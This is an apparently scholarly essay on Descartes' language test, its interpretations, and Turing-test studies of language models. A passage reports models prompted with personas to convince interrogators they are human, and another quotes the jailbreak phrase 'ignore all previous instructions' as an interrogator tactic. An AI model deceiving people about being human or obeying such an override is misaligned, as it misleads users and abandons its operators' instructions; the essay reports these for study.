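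Several inventors built speaking machines in the decades after La Mettrie's death. In 1779 the St Petersburg Academy of Science offered a prize for explaining how we pronounce the vowels A, E, I, O and U and building an instrument to reproduce them. Christian Gottlieb Kratzenstein won it with organ pipes fitted with reeds. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian inventor, began work on a speaking machine in the same period and published a book about it in 1791.

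In 1778, a canon in Paris named Mical made a ceramic head that could utter a few phrases. He destroyed it, and in 1783 the Academy of Science reported on its successors, two huge bronze heads. The anatomist Félix Vicq d'Azyr called their speech a "very imperfect" imitation of the human voice, while another writer thought they said enough to have the gift of speech. According to an anonymous count writing in the *Journal de Paris*, the public heard the machine pronounce four whole phrases but soon grew impatient and wanted it to pronounce any word in the dictionary.

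Kempelen's and Kratzenstein's machines made speech sounds but did not answer anyone, and Mical's heads could say only a few phrases. None came close to passing the language test, but they made it more believable that the voice is a mechanism, as Descartes and Cordemoy had both maintained.

A proposal by one of Mical's admirers makes it clearer that the talking machines could not choose what to say. In 1785 a writer named Montmignon imagined a keyboard instrument on which each key would sound one element of speech. He calculated that fourteen voices and twenty-two articulations would cover all French pronunciation, so thirty-six keys could produce any French sentence. But Montmignon meant the instrument for deaf people, who would decide what it said by choosing which keys to press.

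The count thought the heads lacked intention. He wrote that even the dullest people put intention into what they say, because for them thought is never separated from language, whereas a parrot speaks without intention. Arnaud notes that critics expected inventors to correct the heads' pronunciation within a few years and objected more to their lack of naturalness and intention. However, the count was talking mainly about accent and gesture, which an actor can supply for lines somebody else wrote, and a machine with a perfect accent could still fail to answer a question.

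### The arrangement nobody described

Chomsky's main objection, in Superphysics' version, is that La Mettrie and others who attributed human abilities to a more complex organisation of the body made no serious attempt to show how that organisation could produce them. The Cartesians had at least tried to explain in mechanical terms what animals and the human body do. They then found that they could not explain in this way how people use language freely, without their surroundings or bodily states determining what they say. La Mettrie replied that the human body is a more complicated machine.

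La Mettrie sketches a mechanism for speech. Words strike the fibres of the brain as a sound sets a violin string vibrating, and the fibres are "stimulated to render or repeat" them. Sight leaves images of objects in the brain, to which words become attached. Once these signs are in place, he says, the soul "necessarily examines their relations". The vibrating fibres would account for an echo or a parrot, and the attached images for a child who can name a spoon. But someone who answers a question has to choose among the many things they could say about spoons. La Mettrie assigns this choice to the examining soul, which he has identified with the imagination, a part of the brain whose way of acting he calls unknown.

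La Mettrie admits that he connects thought with matter "without being able to see the links". He says he is content not to know how matter comes to feel or think, since nobody knows the nature of motion either. He could add that Descartes did no better, because attributing apt replies to an immaterial mind does not explain how the mind finds them. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to have explained speech by the soul, but it helps La Mettrie less, because he had said that a skilled enough craftsman could build a talking man and could not tell the craftsman what to build.

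## What kind of claim Descartes was making

Suppose a craftsman had built La Mettrie's talking man, and it answered whatever people said to it. If Descartes had predicted that no machine would ever do this, the talking man would prove him wrong. If he had only judged it too improbable to take seriously, his judgment could still have been reasonable. If he had claimed that machines cannot use words to express thoughts, the talking man's answers alone would not refute him.

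Descartes never encountered such a machine, so he never had to say which of these he meant, and his text gives some support to each.

### What failing and passing can show

Nitric acid does not dissolve gold, so a ring that dissolves in it is not gold. A ring that survives may be platinum, and surviving would prove that it was gold only if gold alone resisted the acid. Similarly, a negative test for thought can show only that behaviour does not come from thought, while a positive test can show that it does.

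The language test can be used to deny that something has a mind or to conclude that it has one, and each use needs a different assumption. When Descartes concludes that a parrot has no reason because it cannot converse, he assumes that anything with reason could converse. To conclude that my neighbour has a mind because he converses, I have to assume that nothing without a mind could do so. A talking machine could refute the second assumption but would not affect the first.

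Anyone who thinks Descartes made a claim about outputs should therefore take the test as positive too. If no machine will ever reply aptly to everything, then anything that does is more than a machine. Newman, in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, lists half a dozen modern studies that take both of Descartes' tests this way. He thinks they are mistaken and that the tests in the *Discourse* are only negative.

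### A prediction about what machines will say

Much of Descartes' wording sounds like a prediction. He says that machines could "never" use words as we do, and that they would "without fail" fall short in some of their actions. He also says that we would "toujours", which can mean "still" or "always", have two very certain means of recognising them. On the page that gives his translation, Massey takes the language test to be whether the subject can reply suitably to every remark that someone might make to it, and he does not mention how the subject arrives at the reply.

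In *Classical AI linguistic understanding and the insoluble Cartesian problem*, González (2019) sets the argument out in steps. Machines are physical, and physical things can produce only finite, inflexible linguistic outputs. Whatever produces only such outputs cannot think, so machines cannot think. A single machine that spoke flexibly would falsify the premise about physical things. González adds that even a machine that used words would be only an ingenious contrivance that imitated us. But the steps infer a lack of thought from inflexible speech, so they cannot show that a machine that spoke flexibly would not think. For that conclusion, he argues separately that understanding requires first-person awareness of meaning, which no algorithm can supply.

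Descartes' phrase "morally impossible" means impossible only for practical purposes, which counts against reading his claim as an absolute prediction. He had also told readers of the *Treatise on Man* that, because God made the machine he was describing, they could reasonably credit it with more kinds of movement than Descartes himself could imagine.

A single machine that could respond sensibly to whatever people said to it would refute Descartes' prediction. Nobody could test this completely, because there is no end to what people might say. But nobody has tested a neighbour completely either, so a critic of Descartes would only need to hold the machine to the standard we apply to each other.

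### A bet about how much fits into a body

Cottingham (2006), in *Cartesian dualism*, a chapter first published in 1992, says that Descartes could not absolutely rule out that God could make a thinking, talking being out of purely material parts, and that the argument from speech gives Descartes only an overwhelming probability. This is more cautious than Newman's description of Cottingham's reading, which is that it commits Descartes to assumptions about machines that Cottingham thinks we now know to be false.

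Cottingham thinks part of the difficulty for Descartes was that he could not see how enough simple mechanisms could fit in a brain to produce human conversation. Descartes dissected bodies eagerly, but at the level he could observe he found only pushes and pulls, like those of cogs and pumps. In another essay, *Immaterial soul and embodied human being*, Cottingham says that Descartes' mechanical explanations "ground to a halt" at thought and language. On this account, Descartes brought in the soul where his explanations ran out, and Cottingham compares it to the "God of the gaps" that some people invoke to explain what science has not yet explained.

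If this is right, scientists can refute Descartes without building a machine that talks. Cottingham thinks the argument is hard to defend now that we know the cerebral cortex has more than ten billion connections. He also doubts that it can be defended now that chess machines respond suitably to an indefinite range of moves, in ways that even their programmers cannot predict.

The brain's connections show that it has room for an enormous number of organs, but not that any arrangement of them produces speech. Chess machines are evidence against Descartes' premise that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, since one arrangement deals with positions that nobody foresaw. They do not refute his conclusion that no machine could, in practice, act in every situation as reason lets us act. Descartes expected machines to surpass us at particular tasks, and a chess machine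 that cannot discuss the weather is like his clock, which tells time better than we do but does not reason.

Wheeler accepts Cottingham's interpretation and calls Descartes' claim "a scientifically informed empirical bet". According to Wheeler, Descartes took every working machine he knew of to be a collection of special-purpose parts, but thought other kinds of machine were conceivable. The claim would therefore be false if someone built a machine with enough of these parts, or with a single mechanism that served every purpose.

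Artificial intelligence researchers tried to build general-purpose mechanisms. One was Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, which made plans by reducing the difference between the present state of the world and a goal. Writing in 2008, Wheeler thought such programs had not answered Descartes because of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to what one is doing. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot needs its power source, which is on a wagon in a room with a bomb. It pulls the wagon out and is blown up, because the bomb was on the wagon too. An improved robot is so busy checking every side effect of every plan that it never acts.

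Wheeler also notices that "all kinds of situations" usually means a wide range of situations, not every possible one. If Descartes' reason is universal only in this loose sense, it might be a collection of special skills, and a machine might match it. This would also weaken the negative test, because if human reason has gaps, a creature's failure at some task does not show that it has no reason.

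Descartes used the phrase "universal instrument" for the body as well as for reason. In an earlier paper, *Brute to the Brutes*, Cottingham quotes his remark that God wanted our body to work "like a universal instrument", always operating in the same way by its own laws. Descartes probably meant only that the body follows the same laws whatever happens to it. Such a body does not adapt to new situations as reason does.

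Descartes writes "morally impossible" only about action, so whether the phrase also applies to speech depends on how his two tests are related. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* presents them as two arguments. Wheeler thinks speech is a special case of action, because Descartes' explanation of why machines fall short comes after both tests and does not mention language.

### Using words in order to say something

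Newman points out that saying machines cannot do something may mean that they cannot exhibit a certain behaviour, or that they cannot produce it by a certain process. He thinks Descartes meant only the second. His main evidence is the word "pour" in Descartes' sentence saying that machines could never put words together, as we do, *in order to* declare our thoughts. A machine has no thoughts, so it cannot do anything in order to declare them. In Newman's view this is a strict impossibility, and Descartes would not have to withdraw his claim if a machine talked perfectly.

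Newman treats the practical impossibility as a separate, more modest claim about machines built like people, with two legs, two hands and a mouth. On his reading, such machines could not hold enough dispositions to imitate everything our reason lets us do, but God could build a more complex one. A machine that failed to imitate some behaviour would therefore fail because of its design, not because it was a machine. Newman thus denies that Descartes underestimated what machines could imitate.

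Newman distinguishes behaviour that comes from a creature's own conscious purposes from behaviour that serves the purposes of whoever made or used it. He illustrates the difference with an example from Aquinas, in which an arrow flies straight to its target as if guided by reason, but the aim belongs to the archer. Our blood's circulation also serves a purpose, but we do not circulate it in order to stay alive. Newman thinks Descartes put everything machines do in the same class as the arrow's flight. On this view, a machine that wished its owner good morning would be carrying out its maker's purpose and would have none of its own.

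Other parts of the *Discourse* support Newman's emphasis. Descartes says that machines' failures would reveal that the machines do not act from knowledge, and that parrots cannot show that they think what they say. In both places he is interested in what lies behind the behaviour.

### How to expose a machine

If machines can imitate reasoned behaviour, a single clever action cannot show where it came from. Newman calls Descartes' tests "unmasking" tests, and sets out their reasoning as follows:

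1. Assume that an animal's clever action comes from reason.
2. Reason is universal, so the animal should act with similar sense in many other situations, as far as its body allows.
3. Experiments designed to bring out this behaviour consistently fail to do so.
4. So the clever action did not come from reason.

He illustrates this with a modern experiment on the *Sphex* wasp, whose routine looks like planning until someone interferes with it. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed its young, drags it to the entrance of its burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. On one occasion this happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

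Descartes did not require so dramatic a failure. Newman thinks he also did not set a level of cleverness above which behaviour counts as reasoned. Montaigne had thought that richer results show richer faculties, but Descartes took outdoing us at one task while being helpless at others as a sign of mechanism. Newman also thinks that a failure that exposes mechanism is best taken to show something about the behaviour, not the whole creature. The wasp's checking would then be mechanical, but it would take a further argument to rule out reason elsewhere in the wasp.

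Newman accepts that some machines might never be exposed as such. An extraordinarily complex one could defeat the most ingenious experimenters, and someone could design one that now and then started a conversation unprompted by its surroundings. He says this does not harm Descartes' case, which requires only that people can expose some machines.

This makes Descartes' position safer than his text suggests. He calls his tests "very certain" means, and a method that works only on less complex machines is not very certain, although Newman can reply that the method gives certainty whenever a machine fails. A more serious difficulty is that Newman thinks a suitable machine could perfectly imitate speech that responds to a stimulus, including other people's speech, but Descartes' example of what no machine could do is replying to what people say. Descartes grants the machine apt responses to touch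 but not to the meaning of remarks, and Newman grants it both.

### The letter to Newcastle

Newman's interpretation also has to fit Descartes' letter to Newcastle, which says that only apt words or signs that express no passion can assure an observer that a body contains a soul. Newman admits that, on its face, the letter commits Descartes to a positive test, and so to a naive view of what machines can imitate.

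Newman is "inclined to resist" this conclusion. He says that Descartes discusses a positive test nowhere else, and that the passage is too short to settle important questions. It leaves open whether Descartes had changed his mind since the *Discourse*, whether he was thinking of every possible machine or only of machines with organs like ours, and whether he considered imitation practically impossible or impossible in some stronger sense. Newman also wonders how much of what people ordinarily say would count, and how a remark can suit its context without being a response to it. He does not answer these questions, because he thinks several answers would be consistent with his interpretation.

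These are good questions, but they mostly concern how strong Descartes' claim was and how much speech it covered. Whatever the answers, Descartes still says that some speech can assure an observer that a soul is present. The letter is also less isolated than Newman says. In February 1649 Descartes told Henry More that speech is the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. In April he told More that animals never reach a point where anyone can detect a "certain sign of thought" in them, a remark Newman himself quotes. If a machine could give the same sign without thinking, the sign would not be certain.

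Newman could reply that by "speech" Descartes means words that really express thoughts, so speech is by definition a certain sign of thought. But an observer would then have to know that a creature was thinking before deciding that it was speaking. Descartes told Newcastle what can assure people who examine us from outside that we have thoughts, and such people could not use that sign.

The simpler reading is that Descartes believed in a positive test that was certain enough to act on. He thought speech showed that other people had minds, much as getting Latin out of a coded letter shows that the reader has found the right code. On this view, Newman is right that Descartes left room for a perfect imitation, since Descartes never called it a contradiction. But he does not seem to have expected one, and he relied on there being none when he took speech as proof of a soul.

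### Chomsky on ordinary speech

Chomsky's *Cartesian Linguistics*, first published in 1966, begins with facts about how people talk. Chomsky calls them the creative aspect of language use, and there are three:

- **Unbounded:** people constantly say things that they have never said or heard before, and there is no fixed list of what they can say.
- **Stimulus-free:** what they say is not fixed by anything in their surroundings or bodily state that an observer could identify independently.
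- **Appropriate:** what they say nevertheless suits the situation, and other people recognise that it does.

A man looking out at the rain may mention the washing, complain about his landlord, or say nothing. Once he has spoken, an observer can usually find something in the scene that led to the remark, but could not have predicted the remark from it. Chomsky's qualification "independently identifiable" therefore matters, because with it he does not have to claim that speech has no causes.

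A machine could easily have some of these properties without the others. A machine that chose words at random could produce endless strings that did not depend on its surroundings, but they would almost never suit the occasion. Descartes' machine that cries out when touched speaks appropriately, but the touch determines what it says. An explanation of ordinary speech has to account for all three properties occurring together.

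On Chomsky's reading, Descartes supposed a further principle, the mind, because mechanical principles could not explain this combination. This is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals. A doctor reasons the same way from symptoms to a disease, and may change the diagnosis when a better one comes along. Cottingham calls the argument in the *Discourse* "Chomskian", and admits the word is an anachronism.

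The *Discourse* directly supports two of the three properties. Descartes speaks there of arranging words "variously" and of answering the sense of whatever people say. The third, that speech is stimulus-free, comes mainly from the letters, where he excludes signs that express a passion. The answers he asks for in the *Discourse* have an obvious stimulus, the question. This tension underlies Newman's doubt about remarks that suit their context. Chomsky can reply that a question prompts an answer without fixing which one. If you ask after my brother, I may say that he is well, that he owes me money, or that I would rather not discuss him.

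Historians have objected that Chomsky's "Cartesian" linguistics draws more on the Port-Royal *Grammar* than on Descartes. This objection bears more on his history of grammar than on his interpretation of the language test, which he can support from the *Discourse* and Descartes' letters.

If a mind is the best explanation of speech like this, hearing such speech is good evidence of a mind. Philosophy Now's *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* presents Descartes' argument as an inference from the distinctive character of human language use to a mind like our own. But the evidence is strong only if rival explanations are poor. A machine whose speech had all three properties would provide a rival explanation, even if its makers could not say how it worked, because it would show that a mechanism is enough to produce such speech.

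### What each reading costs

The prediction about outputs would give Descartes the most if it were true. He could identify machines and also be sure that anyone who talks sensibly has a mind. A single machine that talked sensibly would remove that assurance, leaving him only with a way to tell that some creatures do not think.

If Descartes was making a bet, how strongly speech indicates a mind depends on what machines exist. In 1637 a voice that answered sensibly from behind a curtain almost certainly belonged to a person. The same conversation would be much weaker evidence to a listener who knew that talking machines were common. The listener could draw the curtain and find a human body, but would then be relying on the body rather than on speech, and Descartes did not let Henry More infer a mind in animals from their eyes and ears.

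Nothing a machine says could count for or against the claim about production, so Descartes needs some other reason to hold that bodies cannot think. He gives one in Part IV of the *Discourse*, where he argues that because he can doubt that his body exists, he could exist without it. Cottingham calls this one of the most notorious non sequiturs in the history of philosophy. Arnauld objected to the later version in the *Meditations*, arguing that mind and body might be necessarily connected in a way that our limited intellects fail to perceive.

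Descartes also told a critic that when he examined the nature of body, he found nothing in it that savoured of thought. Cottingham replies that Descartes would never have accepted this kind of argument from the scholastics. If they had said they found nothing in matter that savoured of fire or life, he would have told them to consider what very small particles could do in complex arrangements.

Another problem with Newman's interpretation is that he leaves open whether there is any human behaviour that only reason could plausibly explain. If some machines are too complex for anyone to expose as machines, then my neighbour, whom nobody has exposed, might be one of them. Descartes' tests would still give me grounds for calling the wasp a machine, but not for thinking that my neighbour isn't one.

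## Conversation tests with computers, from Turing to language models

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a conversation test for machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), before anyone could hold a typed conversation with a machine, which became possible in the 1960s. He started from a party game, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written questions and answers with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part, and he proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" Researchers now usually run the game with a person and a machine, and the interrogator tries to tell which is the person.

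### A pencil line in Turing's papers

Turing's game resembles Descartes' language test, and Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, argues that the resemblance is no coincidence. In his June 1949 lecture "The Mind of Mechanical Man", the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson denied that machines could match the brain. Turing replied in his 1950 paper, and the archive of King's College, Cambridge, holds the copy of the lecture he worked from. Two passages are marked with heavy pencil lines, which the archive's notes attribute to Turing. One is the passage he quotes and answers in the paper. The other is Jefferson's summary of Part V of the *Discourse*, including the parrot and both of Descartes' tests, where Turing pressed so hard that the line left a dent through five pages.

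Turing therefore almost certainly knew Descartes' test before he published his own. The line does not show that he took the idea from Descartes, since he could have thought of the game before he read the lecture. Abramson allows for this, saying that Descartes' views at least helped to crystallise Turing's conception and at most gave him the whole idea.

Jefferson was a materialist who wanted to refute Descartes' dualism, yet he thought that no computer would ever pass Descartes' language test. Descartes had explained the limits of machines by their lack of a soul. Jefferson instead cited the nervous system, which he believed was far more varied and flexible than physicists suppose.

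### What Turing wanted the conversation to show

Abramson argues that both Turing and Descartes used conversation as evidence of something inside the speaker, whereas many readers have taken Turing to mean that thinking is nothing more than talking like a person. Descartes thought conversation showed the presence of an immaterial soul, while Turing, on Abramson's reading, held that a computer thinks only if its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who can read its program.

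Turing answered an objection from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who held that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to do. He replied that machines could learn, and that their teachers would often not know quite what was going on inside them. But he thought that arranging a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form someone had planned would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". Leibniz's automaton, which turns at the right corners because its maker knew the streets, would count as cheating by this standard, and so would a talking machine with a stock of prepared answers. Turing was confident that no machine built this way would win the imitation game.

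Abramson thinks Descartes was just as confident that whatever passed the language test was not a mere machine, and that a single counterexample would have forced him to reconsider his dualism. Abramson rejects a weaker reading, on which Descartes believed only that any given talker very probably has a soul and so could dismiss a rare exception. He argues that if somebody built one talking machine, others could copy it until such machines were common, and speech would then no longer make a soul probable. The argument is good, but it depends on extending "morally impossible" from the action test to the language test.

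### Judges, standards and time

Turing conceded that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks in a way very unlike ours, so losing would not show that it cannot think. Descartes, by contrast, inferred from the failure of parrots and dogs to pass his language test that they have no reason at all.

In Descartes' test, anyone who speaks to the machine can judge it by noticing that its answers miss the point. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and tries to identify it, and the result depends on many interrogators. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, interprets Turing's "average interrogator" as a statistical abstraction that researchers obtain by pooling a jury's verdicts.

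Descartes also sets a different standard from Turing: he wants answers to the sense of what people say, while Turing wants the interrogator to mistake the machine for a person. Turing's machine therefore has to deceive, and it can give itself away by answering too well, for example by spelling perfectly or multiplying in an instant. Neither would count against a machine in Descartes' test. Because answering too well can expose the machine, Kabbach argues that the imitation game demands normal human mistakes. He thinks language models are unlikely to pass because their makers aim for exceptional performance, though he accepts that someone could train them to make the right mistakes.

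Neither Descartes nor Turing set a time limit. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five-minute length and the requirement to fool 30% of judges, often given as rules of the Turing test, come from a prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion. Descartes' "everything" implies a conversation that lasts as long as anyone can think of something new to say.

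### From ELIZA to GPT-4

Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, the first well-known conversation program, in 1966. It looks for a keyword in the user's message and uses a rule to turn the user's words into a reply. In its most famous role it plays a psychotherapist, who can plausibly answer almost anything with a question. The keyword triggers a reply, just as touching a particular spot does on Descartes' imaginary machine. ELIZA's rules ignore what a remark as a whole means, yet people attributed human qualities to the program, a tendency researchers call the ELIZA effect.

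Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, used ELIZA as a baseline when they began testing language models. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen 2023) describes a public online game in which each player talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. Players judged OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best set of instructions, to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people in 66%. They judged ELIZA human in 22% of games, slightly more than the 20% for GPT-3.5, then a recent language model. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2024) reports a more controlled version with five-minute conversations, in which the figures were 54% for GPT-4, 67% for people and again 22% for ELIZA.

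A much larger game, summarised in *Who are you?*, gave similar results. More than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a language model.

In all these games the player compares a single partner with a general idea of how people talk, and a player who calls everyone human will let every machine pass. Turing's test avoids this problem because the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at once and must choose which is human. In earlier experiments of this kind, interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

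### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and the programs waited a little before replying, as a person would.

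The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The shorter one told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background, such as the rules of the game and recent news. The longer one also gave it the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

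| Program | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |

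Across both groups, interrogators took GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human 73% of the time, so they usually rejected the real person in the other window. They could not reliably tell Meta's LLaMa with a persona from a person. Inattentive interrogators could also produce a score near 50%, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators spotted it about three times in four, which shows that they could detect a weak machine.

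GPT-4.5's score of 73% is odd for a test of indistinguishability. Reversing the interrogators' verdicts on the model would have given the right answer nearly three times in four, so the model was detectably different from the people. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and that the model matched their idea of a person better than the people did. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

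### Longer conversations and better detectors

In five minutes, each interrogator had time for only about four remarks to each witness. Jones and Bergen therefore ran the experiment again with 205 new participants and required fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22, but interrogators still did no better than chance at picking out either language model. Their accuracy was no higher when more messages were exchanged.

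Other studies also found no clear benefit from length. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real social media discussions from ones that a language model had written, and longer discussions were not significantly easier. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had programs judge 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. They found no simple relation between length and accuracy, although few of the conversations were very long.

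Hager and colleagues did find that programs could be more accurate than people. The original interrogators had been right 54.6% of the time on these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in machine-written text, was right 89.4% of the time when it was given only the witnesses' messages. The most accurate language model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 77.9% of the time, but its accuracy was 96% when the witness had no persona and 59% when it had one. GPTZero did badly only on ELIZA, which readers might have expected it to catch and which Claude caught every time.

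A detector can identify a machine from patterns in its words, so its success does not show that the machine answered badly. A person with unusual phrasing might be just as easy to identify and still be answering the question. The same applies to spoken conversation, where machines are much easier to identify. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged no speech system human more than 38% of the time, while they judged human speakers human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. An unnatural voice matters to neither Turing's test nor Descartes', because Turing used writing to keep the voice out of his game and Descartes counted the signs of deaf people as speech.

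### Descartes' condition, clause by clause

Scores in the imitation game are an imperfect guide to whether a machine meets Descartes' condition. ELIZA scored 23% overall and GPT-4o scored 21%, although GPT-4o answers questions far better. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one said that an AI would not be so rude. We therefore need to look at how the machines talked and what gave them away.

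Descartes' test requires a machine to arrange its words in varied ways. ELIZA does this only a little, because it draws on a fixed set of rules and what the user has typed. Language models do it easily. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, argues that these models do not use language as we do, but accepts that they plausibly have no limit on the combinations of words they can produce. He cites experiments that found new sentence structures even in the output of GPT-2, an early model, though not everything it wrote was new. GPT-4.5 also talked in two quite different ways when Jones and Bergen changed its instructions.

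The machine must also respond to the meaning of what people say. If this requires only relevant replies, the models mostly succeeded. Interrogators asked about jobs, opinions, feelings and jokes, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful for exposing a machine. The interrogators' most accurate verdicts were often based on how a witness handled questions, for example that it always asked one back. This suggests that the models sometimes dodged questions, but people do too, and a person who changes the subject has usually understood the question.

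Two other tactics were associated with accurate verdicts. Some interrogators typed nonsense or struck keys at random. Others tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics improved accuracy or whether skilful interrogators happened to use them, and few people tried either one. Random letters have no meaning to respond to, although most people would ask about them. The jailbreak is a better test because most people who received that message in a chat would take it as a joke or a strange remark, so a model that treats it as an order has misunderstood what kind of remark it is.

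The models also did much worse when they were told to seem human but not how. Jones and Bergen conclude that even very capable models cannot easily work out which behaviour will look human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take". People seem to have the same weakness, which could be described as a failure to grasp the point of an instruction. The human witnesses were also trying to persuade the interrogator that they were human, and most of them lost to a model with a persona.

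If answering the sense of a remark requires the reply to depend on what the remark means, transcripts cannot show whether a language model does this, because they don't show how the model arrives at its replies.

Descartes' test requires a machine to respond to everything that people say in its presence, and the evidence on this point is thinner. Even in the longer experiment, each interrogator made only about eleven remarks to each witness. In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so the conversations covered little of what people can say.

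Some evidence comes from harder subjects. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) gave a language model the backgrounds of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and had it respond as each of them to thirty statements about whether science describes reality. On average its answers differed from the real ones by only a few percent, though they were more consistent with one another. Rating a statement is much easier than defending a view against objections, so the study does not show that the model could do the latter. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera still think that language models appear to do what Descartes called inconceivable. This seems right for ordinary conversation, although fifteen minutes is a short test, and Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or several hours might be more demanding.

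The last part of Descartes' condition sets the standard at the level of the dullest human being. The models meet it easily. They competed against ordinary students and paid volunteers, and GPT-4.5 beat both. The models had more trouble seeming dull enough to pass as human. One reason interrogators gave that was associated with accurate verdicts was that a witness lacked knowledge "that any AI should know" and so must be human. Descartes expected a machine to give itself away by failing where the dullest person succeeds, but interrogators now also catch machines that succeed where an ordinary person would fail.

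A prediction that no machine would ever match the dullest person in giving relevant and varied answers for as long as the experiments lasted is therefore false. Descartes' wording requires more than this only in that the machine must answer "everything" said to it and, in a stricter sense, must respond to the meaning of what is said.

### Whether a prompted speaker is free

Carchidi would not accept that the models have passed Descartes' test. He measures them against the conditions that Chomsky drew from Descartes, on which ordinary speech is unbounded, stimulus-free and appropriate all at once, and he argues that language models satisfy none of them in the sense that matters:

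- They are controlled by stimuli. A model that receives an input will produce an output, and the output will be a likely continuation of the input. Without instructions to the contrary, it will not decide to say nothing or begin a conversation of its own.
- They are unbounded only weakly. They can combine words without limit, but Chomsky's condition concerns language as a means of expressing thought, and Carchidi doubts that they have any thoughts to express.
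- They are appropriate only in a functional way. Developers train chatbots with people's ratings of their replies, so the replies serve a fixed goal, which is to be useful and acceptable to the user.

He adds that the imitation game cannot show otherwise, because the machine has no choice about taking part.

One could reply that most human speech is prompted too. People answer questions, return greetings and say what their jobs require. In Jones and Bergen's experiments the interrogator always wrote first, so the human witnesses were answering prompts, as the machines were. The *Discourse* requires only that the machine answer what people say, not that it speak first.

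Carchidi answers that a stimulus elicits human speech without causing it, so a person who hears a question may answer in any number of ways, or not at all. The question alone does not determine the model's reply either, since its program normally includes some chance and can reply differently to the same words. But Carchidi rightly points out that chance does not make the model's replies free, just as a person who answered by throwing dice would not be speaking freely.

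This leaves Carchidi with a difference that is hard to observe. Someone who reads two transcripts can see that both witnesses replied suitably and unpredictably, but not that the question elicited one reply and caused the other. His only other behavioural evidence is that models do not stay silent or start conversations unless someone sets them up to do so. That was true of the chatbots he was writing about, but only because of how people had set them up, and an engineer can easily make a program write first. Objecting that the program does so only because of the engineer appeals to where its words come from rather than to what it says. Carchidi partly concedes this. He allows that one could imagine a machine that acted without any prompting, but thinks that our habit of staging tests and giving machines their instructions makes the search for Cartesian creativity "nearly self-defeating".

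Carchidi's third condition faces a similar reply. Children learn what to say partly from the approval and disapproval of adults, and much adult talk aims to please. Carchidi can answer that people also talk when nothing depends on it, as Descartes said when he excluded the magpie's greeting. But a chatbot will also discuss why the moon changes shape if someone asks, so the difference again lies in why it does so.

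### Unfamiliar tasks

Applying Descartes' action test fairly to a language model requires situations for which nobody could have prepared it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover the aim and how to reach it.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading language models scored below 1%. This was the sort of failure Descartes had in mind, in which machines with a wide range of other skills could hardly begin something ordinary people could do. Later models have done far better.

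The scores at release show that Descartes was right to expect a gap between what a machine does well and what it can do when it meets something new. His explanation of the gap is harder to defend. He thought a machine needs a separate disposition of organs for each action, so its makers could fix one failure only by adding a part, and other failures would always remain. But nobody can add a part in advance for an environment they have never seen, so a program that learns to handle such environments must use the same parts for many of them.

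Puzzles on a screen cover only a small part of what Descartes called "toutes les occurrences de la vie" (all the occurrences of life). They have rules and an aim, even if the player has to discover them, while an everyday situation such as a guest arriving early has neither. Erion reads the action test as a test of common sense, so he would want to see how a machine handled that kind of situation.

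## How a language model produces its replies

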